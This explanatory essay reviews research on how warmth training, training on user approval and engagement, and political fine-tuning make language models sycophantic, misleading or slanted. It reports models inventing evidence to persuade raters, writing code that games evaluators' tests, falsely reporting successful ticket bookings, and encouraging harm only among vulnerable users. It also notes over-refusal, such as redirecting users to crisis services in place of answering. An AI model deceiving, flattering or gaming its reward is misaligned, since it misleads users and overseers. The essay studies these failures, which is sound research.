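Even a test with free-text answers misses failures if it stops after one question. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations where a simulated user sent five messages and kept pressing for the answer he wanted. In a typical case, a team lead might want help with a complaint that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, with no evidence that he did. When models gave in, 94% of the failures the judge cited came after the first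 reply.

A user's emotion can also make a model less reliable, even when nobody has trained the model to be warm. For *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to questions from ten tests. Accuracy in medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29% for the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B, partly because it sometimes directed people to crisis services instead of answering. The same remarks made it more honest on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Because a user's distress doesn't make every answer worse, a company has to test its effect on the particular task.

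### Whether the tone or the training did the damage

Fine-tuning can harm a model regardless of the style of the examples, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. They first tested whether the training had weakened the models' safeguards in general, and found that the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

Reply length explained little of the warm models' increase in errors. Their replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals, and shorter replies did contain more errors, but the difference was only 0.32 points per 100 characters. After adjusting for length, the researchers still found an increase of 6.99 points.

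They also trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations in a cold style, with direct, concise and unemotional replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of comparisons.

With this control, garbled facts can't easily explain why only the warm models got worse. GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so any fact it garbled while making them warm probably went into both sets. But the control has two weaknesses. The cold examples also taught the models to be brief and direct, which may itself improve accuracy. And the researchers used a lower learning rate for GPT-4o's cold training, so that model may have had less chance to go wrong.

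Shi and colleagues ran a better comparison by also training models on the original replies, with no change of tone. They used a ShareGPT set about ten times as large and three small models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 with about 8 billion parameters. Training on the unaltered replies did as much harm as training on the warm ones. On the three question sets that both teams used, the three models lost an average of 6.3 points with unaltered replies and 5.9 points with warm ones.

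Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause was the mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions, rather than warmth. That seems right for their models, but those models also lost more general ability than most of those in the *Nature* study. The DeepSeek model's GSM8K score fell by 27 points after the plain training and 23 after the warm training, whereas four of the five models in the *Nature* study held steady on both general tests. The fifth had 8 billion parameters, the same size as the models Shi's team used.

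Both results could therefore be correct. In a small model, almost any training on old chat logs may cause enough forgetting to hide the effect of tone. A larger model may have little forgetting, and tone may account for most of what goes wrong. Neither team tested this explanation by training a large model on the unaltered replies.

An instruction to be warm changes no weights, so any losses it causes can't come from forgetting. Ibrahim and colleagues gave the original Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o nearly the same instructions they had used to rewrite the conversations. The losses were smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning, but they reached 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama when the user stated a wrong belief.

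Shi's team got mixed results with the same kind of instruction. It reduced GPT-4o-mini's score on TriviaQA from 73.2% to 62.0%. It halved Llama-3.1-8B's score in medical reasoning, from 43.4% to 21.7%, but raised its score in mathematics from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because the longer instruction led the model to work through the problem. The effect of a warm instruction depends heavily on the model and the task, but it can lower scores substantially without changing the weights, so forgetting doesn't fully explain the harm.

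### Whether warmth has to bring agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim every way of making a model warm would have the same effect. Their training examples may have taught the model more than a warm tone. The instructions called for validation and reassurance in every reply, but not for replies in which a close friend tells someone he is wrong. A model could fit such examples by learning to use friendly phrases or to smooth over disagreement, and nothing in the training would favour the first.

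In a small experiment reported in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on problems about greatest common divisors in which the user always proposed the correct solution. The model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. The researchers then repeated the training with an added instruction, such as a statement that the user was correct. Most of these instructions reduced the habit, presumably because they already led the model to agree, so training changed its weights less. Instructions to praise the user mostly didn't help, which suggests that praise and agreement are separate habits, at least in this model.

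If models learn accommodation from warm examples by accident, better examples should do less harm. Shi and colleagues tried 4,803 examples built from the training portions of several tests, including ones on mathematics, medicine and emotional support. When all the examples had a warm tone, average scores on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA fell by only about 0.6 points, a tenth of the drop with the ShareGPT conversations. Some of the improvement probably came from practice on similar questions. The warmth still reduced the models' honesty under pressure by 9 to 23 points.

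Another version of this set used a direct tone for mathematics, a firm one with mistaken users, a professional one for medicine and a warm one for emotional support. With this version, honesty under pressure fell by 8 points in Llama and 6 in DeepSeek but rose by 20 in Qwen. However, the models trained to be warm throughout sounded more empathetic and came first in 17 of 18 comparisons. A company that varies the tone may therefore have to give up some warmth.

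Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that the choice of warm examples also affects safety. Four small models fine-tuned on examples of an assistant calmly setting limits with a difficult user were less likely to help with harmful requests than when fine-tuned on generic warm examples, though their MMLU scores fell modestly.

Nobody appears to have repeated the warmth training on a model released in 2026. The FIGS conversations are the closest substitute, because Pulipaka and colleagues scored sycophancy and coldness separately and changed only the instruction. They gave the model an ordinary instruction, an instruction to put accuracy first, or an instruction to be accurate and also acknowledge, in proportion, what the user had said about himself. The table gives the share of test conversations in which the model failed.

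| Model | Instruction | Sycophantic | Ignored or mishandled the user's feelings or choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy with warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accuracy with warmth | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

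A better instruction made Gemini both more honest and more considerate, so the ordinary instruction had left it well short of the best available combination of the two. Beyond that point, there was still a trade-off. Reducing sycophancy from 24.9% to 7.4% required Gemini to be cold in two out of five conversations.

The failure rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario and, if a DeepSeek model failed either, kept one it had failed. They also adjusted the third instruction by hand until it scored well under their own rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, it cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in all four models they tried it on, and it required no training.

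In August 2025, a few months after withdrawing a version of GPT-4o because it flattered users, OpenAI made GPT-5 friendlier and announced that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy, according to BGR's *AI Personality Changes*. The announcement gave no figures, and OpenAI described the changes as subtle, with touches such as "Good question". The tests are therefore weak evidence that a large increase in warmth would be equally harmless.

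### Reducing sycophancy and what it costs

A company can also leave the tone alone and train against flattery directly. The simplest successful method trains the model on its own answers, so nobody has to write new ones. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) first asked a model a question neutrally and recorded its reply. They then added a remark such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", where A was wrong, and trained the model to ignore the remark and give its original reply.

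They tried this on four open Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. All five became less sycophantic. None did worse on MMLU, and the two Gemma models with 27 billion parameters did slightly better. Training on replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, gave worse results. This fits the earlier finding that models forget less when they learn from their own output. It may also help explain the harm in Shi's experiment, where new models learned to copy ChatGPT's replies from 2023 or earlier.

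This sycophancy test used MMLU questions with a suggested answer attached. A model that ignores a suggestion in a multiple-choice exam may still give in to an anxious user's fourth message, so the result doesn't show that the method would work in conversations like those in FIGS.

Other methods reduce general usefulness only slightly, or their effect on it is unknown. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports large gains in truthfulness from rewarding better reasoning, with minor losses in coding, mathematics and general knowledge. Without that training, step-by-step reasoning often made sycophancy worse.

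Researchers can also alter the model's internal activity. Persona vectors, which Anthropic helped to develop, are patterns in that activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Software can find the pattern from a plain-language description of the trait. A developer can then suppress the trait by subtracting the pattern while the model runs. Lambert also describes a preventive use, in which the developer adds the pattern during fine-tuning. The model then doesn't need to shift towards sycophancy to fit the examples, so less of the trait remains when the developer removes the pattern afterwards. The added instructions in *Inoculation Prompting* probably work for the same reason.

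Subtracting a pattern could disturb other abilities. Steering a small model towards honesty, for example, lowered its MMLU score by about 2 points. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested ready-made patterns for roles such as a sceptic or a judge. The best of them reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built pattern in a Gemma model, and 98% as much in a Qwen model. The steered models made no new mistakes on 16 factual questions, but the experiment didn't otherwise test general ability, and 16 questions are far too few to rule out a loss.

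The most worrying drawback is that a model that has learned to keep its answer when a user disagrees may also keep it when the user is right. Neither MMLU nor a sycophancy test would detect this. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested for it with two kinds of follow-up. When a model had answered correctly, a user proposed a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. When the model had answered wrongly, it received a note with evidence for the right answer. A good model should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

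They used preference optimisation to train four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to resist the first kind of pressure. Three of the models became firmer on all four question sets, but on three of those sets each also became worse at correcting itself when given evidence. In the most extreme case, on a fact-checking set, Llama-3.1-8B gave in to pressure 32.9 points less often but also accepted good evidence 53.7 points less often. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, seldom gave in before the training, which made it give in more often.

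A model's score on an ordinary test can even improve while this happens. After the same training on algebra problems, Llama-3.2-3B's first-attempt accuracy rose by 4.9 points, but the rate at which it corrected its mistakes after seeing a worked solution fell by 18.7 points. Suppose a shop trained its assistant this way and a customer pointed out that the manual gives a noise figure for the kettle. The assistant might keep insisting that no figure exists, and the shop would not see this problem in its test scores.

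Training on both skills together reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Ma and colleagues found that both behaviours rely on much of the same internal machinery in these models, which would make it hard to suppress one without the other. Larger models may separate them better. In FIGS, all eight models always changed position when the user produced good evidence, even when instructed to put accuracy first. That result comes from instructions, not training, so a provider that wants a firmer model has some reason to try rewriting the instructions before retraining it.

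## What happens when models are trained on approval and engagement

The researchers who trained warm models decided in advance how the models should sound, but a company that trains on ratings rewards whatever the raters liked. Its model may become flattering or persuasive even if nobody at the company wanted that.

Suppose a tenant gives an assistant his 40-page lease and asks whether he may take in a lodger. The lease forbids subletting the whole flat but doesn't mention lodgers. The assistant could explain this and suggest asking the landlord. Or it could tell him that he may, wrongly cite a clause about bicycle storage as support, and add that most modern leases allow lodgers. The tenant asked because he didn't want to read 40 pages, so he doesn't discover the error. The second reply sounds more helpful, and he gives it a thumbs up.

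If 73% of people in his position prefer the second reply, a reward model fitted to their choices will score it about one point higher, and training will make replies like it more common. Ratings have the opposite effect where users can check the answer, because a programmer whose code crashes will probably give the reply a thumbs down. The same training can therefore make a model more accurate on the questions that users check and more convincing on the ones they don't, much as Barnes predicted in 2021.

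### Wrong answers that people believed

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on people. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one task, a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but most people would need a quarter of an hour to read it.

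The researchers used two reward models for this task. They trained one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models, and the other on judgements of similar question-and-answer arguments. In a second task, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote programs, and students had ten minutes to test each one. A pilot study had shown that the students mostly tried a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests available.

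| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Rise in wrong answers accepted, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 23.5 |
| Questions, task-specific judgements | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 24.1 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 18.3 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the Chatbot Arena reward, it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the result. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. The trained model cherry-picked or invented evidence for its wrong answers and made consistent but untrue arguments. The programming model learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed harder ones. Its code also became less readable, which made the remaining mistakes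 harder to find.

The evaluators had a reason to be careful, since a correct judgement on the reading task paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50. But they had a time limit, so the experiment shows what raters reward when they can't check answers properly. People with an hour for each answer might have rewarded something better. The models were also small and are now old.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later examined a wider range of misleading language, including "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements. After training on ratings, more than 80% of the model's replies received the top satisfaction score, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. In a shopping test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, paltering, weasel words and unverified claims, which a shop measuring only customer satisfaction would have missed.

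### Why further training can undo the gain

A reward model approximates what the company wants, so a language model's reward score can keep rising after its performance at the job has stopped improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting new human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, tuned a language model to score well on one of these smaller models, and tracked its score from the gold model.

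The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score, one for re-ranking and one for reinforcement learning:

re-ranking: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the tuned model and the original, so it measures how far the tuning has moved the model. The original model's average score is set to zero. The constant α describes how much true improvement the tuning brings, and β how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. Both can depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it was trained on.

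For re-ranking, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2 (a KL divergence of 4 nats), which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 drafts. Choosing from 12 drafts brings 86% of the greatest possible gain, while choosing from 22,000 brings only 75%, because with so many drafts the winner is more often one that the reward model has scored too high. Gao and colleagues settled on their re-ranking formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

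Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall in true quality. Suppose the model's score is the true quality of a reply plus random noise that varies just as much. On average, half of any improvement in the score will be real, so true quality will rise more slowly than the score but won't fall. It falls only if the reward model's errors are worse among the highest-scoring replies, as they are when an assistant has learned to invent lease clauses.

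Developers hope that a penalty for drifting from the original model will prevent this. In these experiments the penalty acted like stopping training early and did not raise the peak gold score, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. Larger reward models and more data did help. Learning directly from pairs of replies, without a separate reward model, doesn't seem to help. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same reinforcement-learning formula to such methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. How much data a company needs is harder to say. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect.

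The gold model stood in for the raters, so the curve shows the gap between a reward model and the people it imitates. More ratings can narrow that gap, but not the one Wen and colleagues measured between what people approve of and what is correct. For example, a reward model that perfectly predicted the tenant's preferences would still give the reply about clause 22 the higher score.

### How much flattery comes from ratings

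Training on approval can also reward agreement with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this in Anthropic's rating data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choices. No feature changed the probability that raters preferred a reply by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, but raters also favoured truthful replies.

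The researchers then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They gave it 266 popular misconceptions, each with one reply that agreed convincingly and one that corrected the user. The agreeing reply scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher in 45% of cases. The agreeing replies were unusually strong because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 drafts.

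During reinforcement learning with this reward model, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But re-ranking an earlier Claude model's replies with the same reward model made some kinds of sycophancy less common. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so ratings couldn't be the whole cause.

Many later papers blamed ratings for sycophancy anyway. To check this, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models at every stage of training for whether they abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed the user's opinions, and flattered people who asked for personal advice. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models were on average about as sycophantic as the finished versions. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by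 an average of 4.2 points. On personal advice, the big increase came earlier, from 41–53% in the untuned models to 75–84% after supervised fine-tuning.

This is good evidence that a company can't remove flattery just by fixing its ratings, but it doesn't rule out ratings as a cause. Developers often take fine-tuning examples from other chatbots, whose makers may have trained them on approval, so a model can learn flattery from ratings indirectly. Training once on a fixed set of preferences is also a milder test than repeatedly training a live product on its latest user ratings.

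Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that how strongly raters prefer agreeable replies depends on how a company collects its ratings. Across all cases, raters preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries designed to capture diverse values. The researchers also separated cases where the user was right, and deserved agreement, from those where he wasn't. When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

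Training can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency for the model to agree. When training penalizes drift from the original model, the ideal result multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(score/penalty weight), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose raters choose an agreeing reply over an otherwise equal one 55% of the time, which gives it a score about 0.2 points higher. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^2, or about 7.4, so a model that agreed half the time before training would agree 88% of the time afterward.

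*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this kind of amplification and proposes correcting it by finding the model closest to the fully trained one that agrees with users no more than it did before this training. The small increases that Yang and colleagues measured suggest that real training rarely amplifies sycophancy as much as is mathematically possible. Developers stop early, and the ratings also reward other qualities, some of which conflict with flattery. A company that trains harder, or gives those qualities less weight, has less protection against sycophancy.

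### Learning which users to mislead

Unlike the raters whom companies pay to compare replies, users give thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on such ratings from simulated users, alternating between conversation and training until satisfaction stopped rising.

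In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the system's response, so the assistant learned to report a successful booking. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York. In another setting, users wanted encouragement to take drugs or commit violence, and the assistant learned to give it. It also learned to agree with extreme political views and to leave out the drawbacks of harmful things users were considering.

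It isn't surprising that the model learned to behave badly, because the researchers had written the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. In the more informative experiment, only 2% of the users in the therapy setting were vulnerable users who rewarded it. The assistant learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them, while giving the others proper advice. Its average behaviour looked fine, and standard tests often showed no increase in sycophancy or toxicity.

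Two remedies helped less than the researchers expected. Mixing safety examples into training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a company false confidence. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, though the assistant sometimes then learned subtler manipulation. The false bookings are perhaps the most realistic result, because any user, gullible or not, would be pleased to hear that the ticket was booked.

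Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users give some support to the concern about vulnerable users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback on Claude conversations that might weaken a person's judgement or control over their life. Users rated these conversations favourably, at least in the short term. However, the ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated better ones. The study shows that approval can be a poor guide in these cases, but it doesn't show that Anthropic trained on it.

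### Competing for a simulated audience

El and Zou trained two small models to compete using sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and published the results at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. In the abstract, they report a 6.3% rise in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% rise in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation.

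The gains are percentage points above 50%, so "6.3%" means that simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitch to the original's about 56.3% of the time. It doesn't mean that the trained model sold 6.3% more goods, since both pitches were for the same product and nobody could decline to buy. The increases in harm are relative to starting rates that were mostly low.

Some of the pairs also combine results from different training runs. Llama's 6.3-point gain in sales comes from the version trained only on the winning pitches, but the 14.0% rise in deception comes from the version also trained on customers' comments. The election pair combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. Only the social media pair uses two figures from the same trained model. The table gives matched figures for the version trained on comments.

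| Arena | Model | Win rate above 50%, in points | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.52 | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.93 | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.04 | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.87 | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.51 | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.43 | 7.78% → 5.53% |

The 188.6% increase is thus about three more posts in every hundred. Some of the errors were small. For example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. Llama produced about one more deceptive pitch in every 300, but an online shop that writes a million pitches would still publish about 3,000 more misleading ones.

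El and Zou also counted populist language in the election messages and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the social media posts. Populist language was already common and rose by about 2 to 3 points when the models learned from comments. One candidate's statement went from calling him a "defender of our Constitution" to attacking "the radical progressive left". Rates of harm increased in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and harm measure, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

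Both exceptions involve Llama on social media, where disinformation fell while engagement rose. A model can evidently gain engagement from this audience without making more false claims. Llama started with the highest disinformation rate, so its rate may simply have had more room to fall.

GPT-4o-mini played the audiences, so the results might not hold for real people. El and Zou's test on people partly addresses this concern, but it covered only Llama's sales pitches, not the gains in votes and engagement. People also checked the GPT-4o-based method used to count harmful messages.

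It is also uncertain how much of the harm came from the audience's preferences, because the main comparison is between a trained model and the same model before training. A model trained on randomly chosen pitches would show whether the audience's choices caused the harm or whether any further training on the model's own pitches would have done the same. Without that comparison, the experiment supports only the claim that training for an audience's approval often brings somewhat more falsehood, and that an instruction to be truthful doesn't reliably stop it.

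### What happened in products with millions of users

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually full account of engagement training at Meta. It describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested each of the last eight against the previous version for a week, on randomly chosen groups of real users. Seven of the eight increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, which measures how regularly people used the characters, and 19.4% in depth, which measures how much active users engaged with them.

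Version 12, the exception, looks like an example of Gao's curve in a real product. Meta's reward model scored version 12's replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, far above the usual range. On conversations from Meta's internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. Depth then fell by 2.9%, and breadth hardly changed. Meta concluded that it had optimized too heavily for the reward model's scores. It has since treated a win rate above 65% as a warning and aimed for about 60%. The next three versions increased engagement again.

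Meta also found live feedback too noisy to use directly as a reward. Its main reward came from trained annotators who ranked replies by how engaging they were. It predicted whether a user would give a thumbs up or continue chatting within ten minutes, but used those predictions only to select training examples. To protect general ability, it mixed in examples from Llama 3.1's original post-training and tracked scores on tests such as MMLU.

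These precautions keep the reward model in line with engagement, but they don't ensure that engagement serves the user's interests. Nie and colleagues list emoji use, preachiness and unnecessary refusals among their main production measures, but not whether the characters agreed with people who were wrong. For a company that earns money from attention, a better reward model could simply be better at finding replies that keep people talking.

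On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

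The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory about each user, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the ratings probably contributed, but this has not been proven. The company was even less sure about memory, because it had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that putting a matching user profile just before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

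OpenAI had tested the update on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results were generally good. A small group of users tried it and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone than flattery. The release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the figures.

By Sunday 27 April, after two days of watching people use the new version, the company had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. Up to the release, the case fits the hidden-cost view, since both the tests and the users' reactions favoured the new version. But the problem soon became clear once hundreds of millions of people had the model.

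Afterwards, OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when user tests looked good. It also planned to let some users try updates early and give feedback, and to describe each update's known limitations. OpenAI cited sycophancy tests when it made GPT-5 friendlier that August, which suggests that it kept at least part of the first promise.

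It said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback, with much more weight on long-term satisfaction, but it didn't promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This change should help with flattery that people enjoy at first and later regret. It is less likely to help the tenant, who may never learn what clause 22 says.

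## Whether ideological slant spoils other work

A slanted model leans the same way for everybody, unlike a flattering one, which leans towards whatever each user already believes. According to the market-restraint view, a company can't add such a slant without spoiling the coding, research and legal work that customers pay for. Whether that is true depends partly on how the slant gets into the model.

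A publisher that wants an assistant to favour low taxes and light regulation could train a model from scratch on text chosen for its politics, or fine-tune an existing model on a few hundred answers written from that standpoint. It could also leave the weights unchanged and add a standing instruction, or a filter that blocks unwelcome replies.

Selecting training text for its slant affects a model's knowledge as well as its opinions, so a model trained on one side's newspapers would miss stories that only the other side covered. Fine-tuning can cause forgetting, and the examples may change the model's whole character instead of only its opinion about tax. An instruction can't cause forgetting, but it is present in every conversation, including one about a spreadsheet. A filter may block a harmless request that contains a banned word.

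### Slant from training text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, measured the political leanings that models pick up from news, forums, books and encyclopedias, and found that these leanings biased the models' detection of hate speech and misinformation. This would matter to a social network if its moderation software classed insults against one party as hate speech but not the same insults against the other. Both tasks are close to politics, though, so the result gives no particular reason to expect the same model to be worse at arithmetic.

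Post-training may explain more of the slant in finished assistants than training text does. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) placed models from the Falcon, Llama and Qwen families on a scale built from surveys of American voters. The models mostly scored near the centre before instruction training, and all three scored close to the typical strong Democrat afterwards. The same training turned them from text predictors into usable assistants, so they became much more useful as they gained the lean. Nobody can say how much the lean itself reduced their usefulness, if at all, because no otherwise identical neutral versions exist. Still, people evidently find assistants with a moderate lean useful.

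Even training for accuracy can give a model a political slant. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models on popular collections of true and false statements and found that these models tended to favour left-leaning political statements. Reward models trained on ordinary human preferences had a similar bias, which was stronger in larger models. The collections might cover topics on which the left happens to be nearer the accepted answer, or the reward models might have learned differences in wording between the true and false statements rather than which were true. The experiment tested how training on truth affects slant, so it doesn't show that a company would make a model less accurate by pushing it to the right or further to the left.

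### Fine-tuning on one side's answers

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, came closest to testing the market-restraint view directly. They had Claude Opus 4 answer 200 economics questions from right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced standpoints. The answers were dry and factually defensible, named no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's checks on fine-tuning data. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers.

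The researchers trained further copies of the model on other small datasets. One contained 50 marketing texts for food supplements, in which research supported every claim. Two more covered food safety, one with false advice and one with accurate advice in the voice of a wellness magazine.

The table compares each copy's score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, with a second measure of its behaviour in the last column. For the economics models, this is how often they picked the left-leaning answer in 159 forced choices on subjects such as criminal justice, education and cultural taste. For the others, it is how firmly they pushed back against users with dangerous delusions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

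| Training examples | GSM8K | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 94.6% | 70% left-leaning choices; pushback 0.74 |
| Right-leaning economics | 94.1% | 42% left-leaning choices |
| Left-leaning economics | 94.5% | 86% left-leaning choices |
| Balanced economics | 94.8% | 59% left-leaning choices |
| Supplement marketing | 95.5% | Pushback 0.59 |
| Accurate food safety, wellness tone | 94.5% | Pushback 0.58 |
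| False food safety | 78.4% | Pushback 0.10 |

The economics models' mathematics scores changed by half a point or less, which could easily be chance, while their politics shifted substantially on subjects the training never mentioned. This is evidence against the market-restraint view, at least in its simple form, because a firm could make an assistant lean right or left without any visible loss in mathematics.

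Only the model trained on false advice got much worse at mathematics, even though its training examples were about food. Graham and colleagues think that a severe slant may interact with general ability, but the model may simply have learned to give wrong answers. In either case, the contrast with the wellness-tone model suggests that false content, rather than tone alone, caused the decline.

Tuning on the wellness tone still did harm. When a user blamed a 5G tower for intrusive thoughts, the original GPT-4.1 firmly corrected him, while the wellness-tone model called it "completely understandable" that he wanted to take decisive action. The supplement model endorsed a user's decision to stop taking antipsychotics even though he was reporting grandiose delusions. A retailer that had tuned its assistant on this marketing copy could not have detected these problems from the mathematics score,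 which rose slightly.

Slant can also turn into factual error on contested subjects. When asked a leading question about the work of Charles Murray, a political scientist known for his claims about race and intelligence, one right-leaning economics model answered that genetic differences explained about 70–80% of the gap between Black and white IQ scores. The original GPT-4.1 had been dismissive of Murray's work. The training set contained nothing about race or intelligence, so checking it for accuracy would not have predicted the answer.

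A company can slant a model this way without meaning to. Fifty examples of workplace advice that attributed individual problems to systems and structures moved GPT-4.1 left about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics set did. Sixty-two answers to practical business questions, on topics such as pricing and revenue forecasts, had about three-quarters the effect of the academic economics answers. Even the balanced economics answers moved the model to the right.

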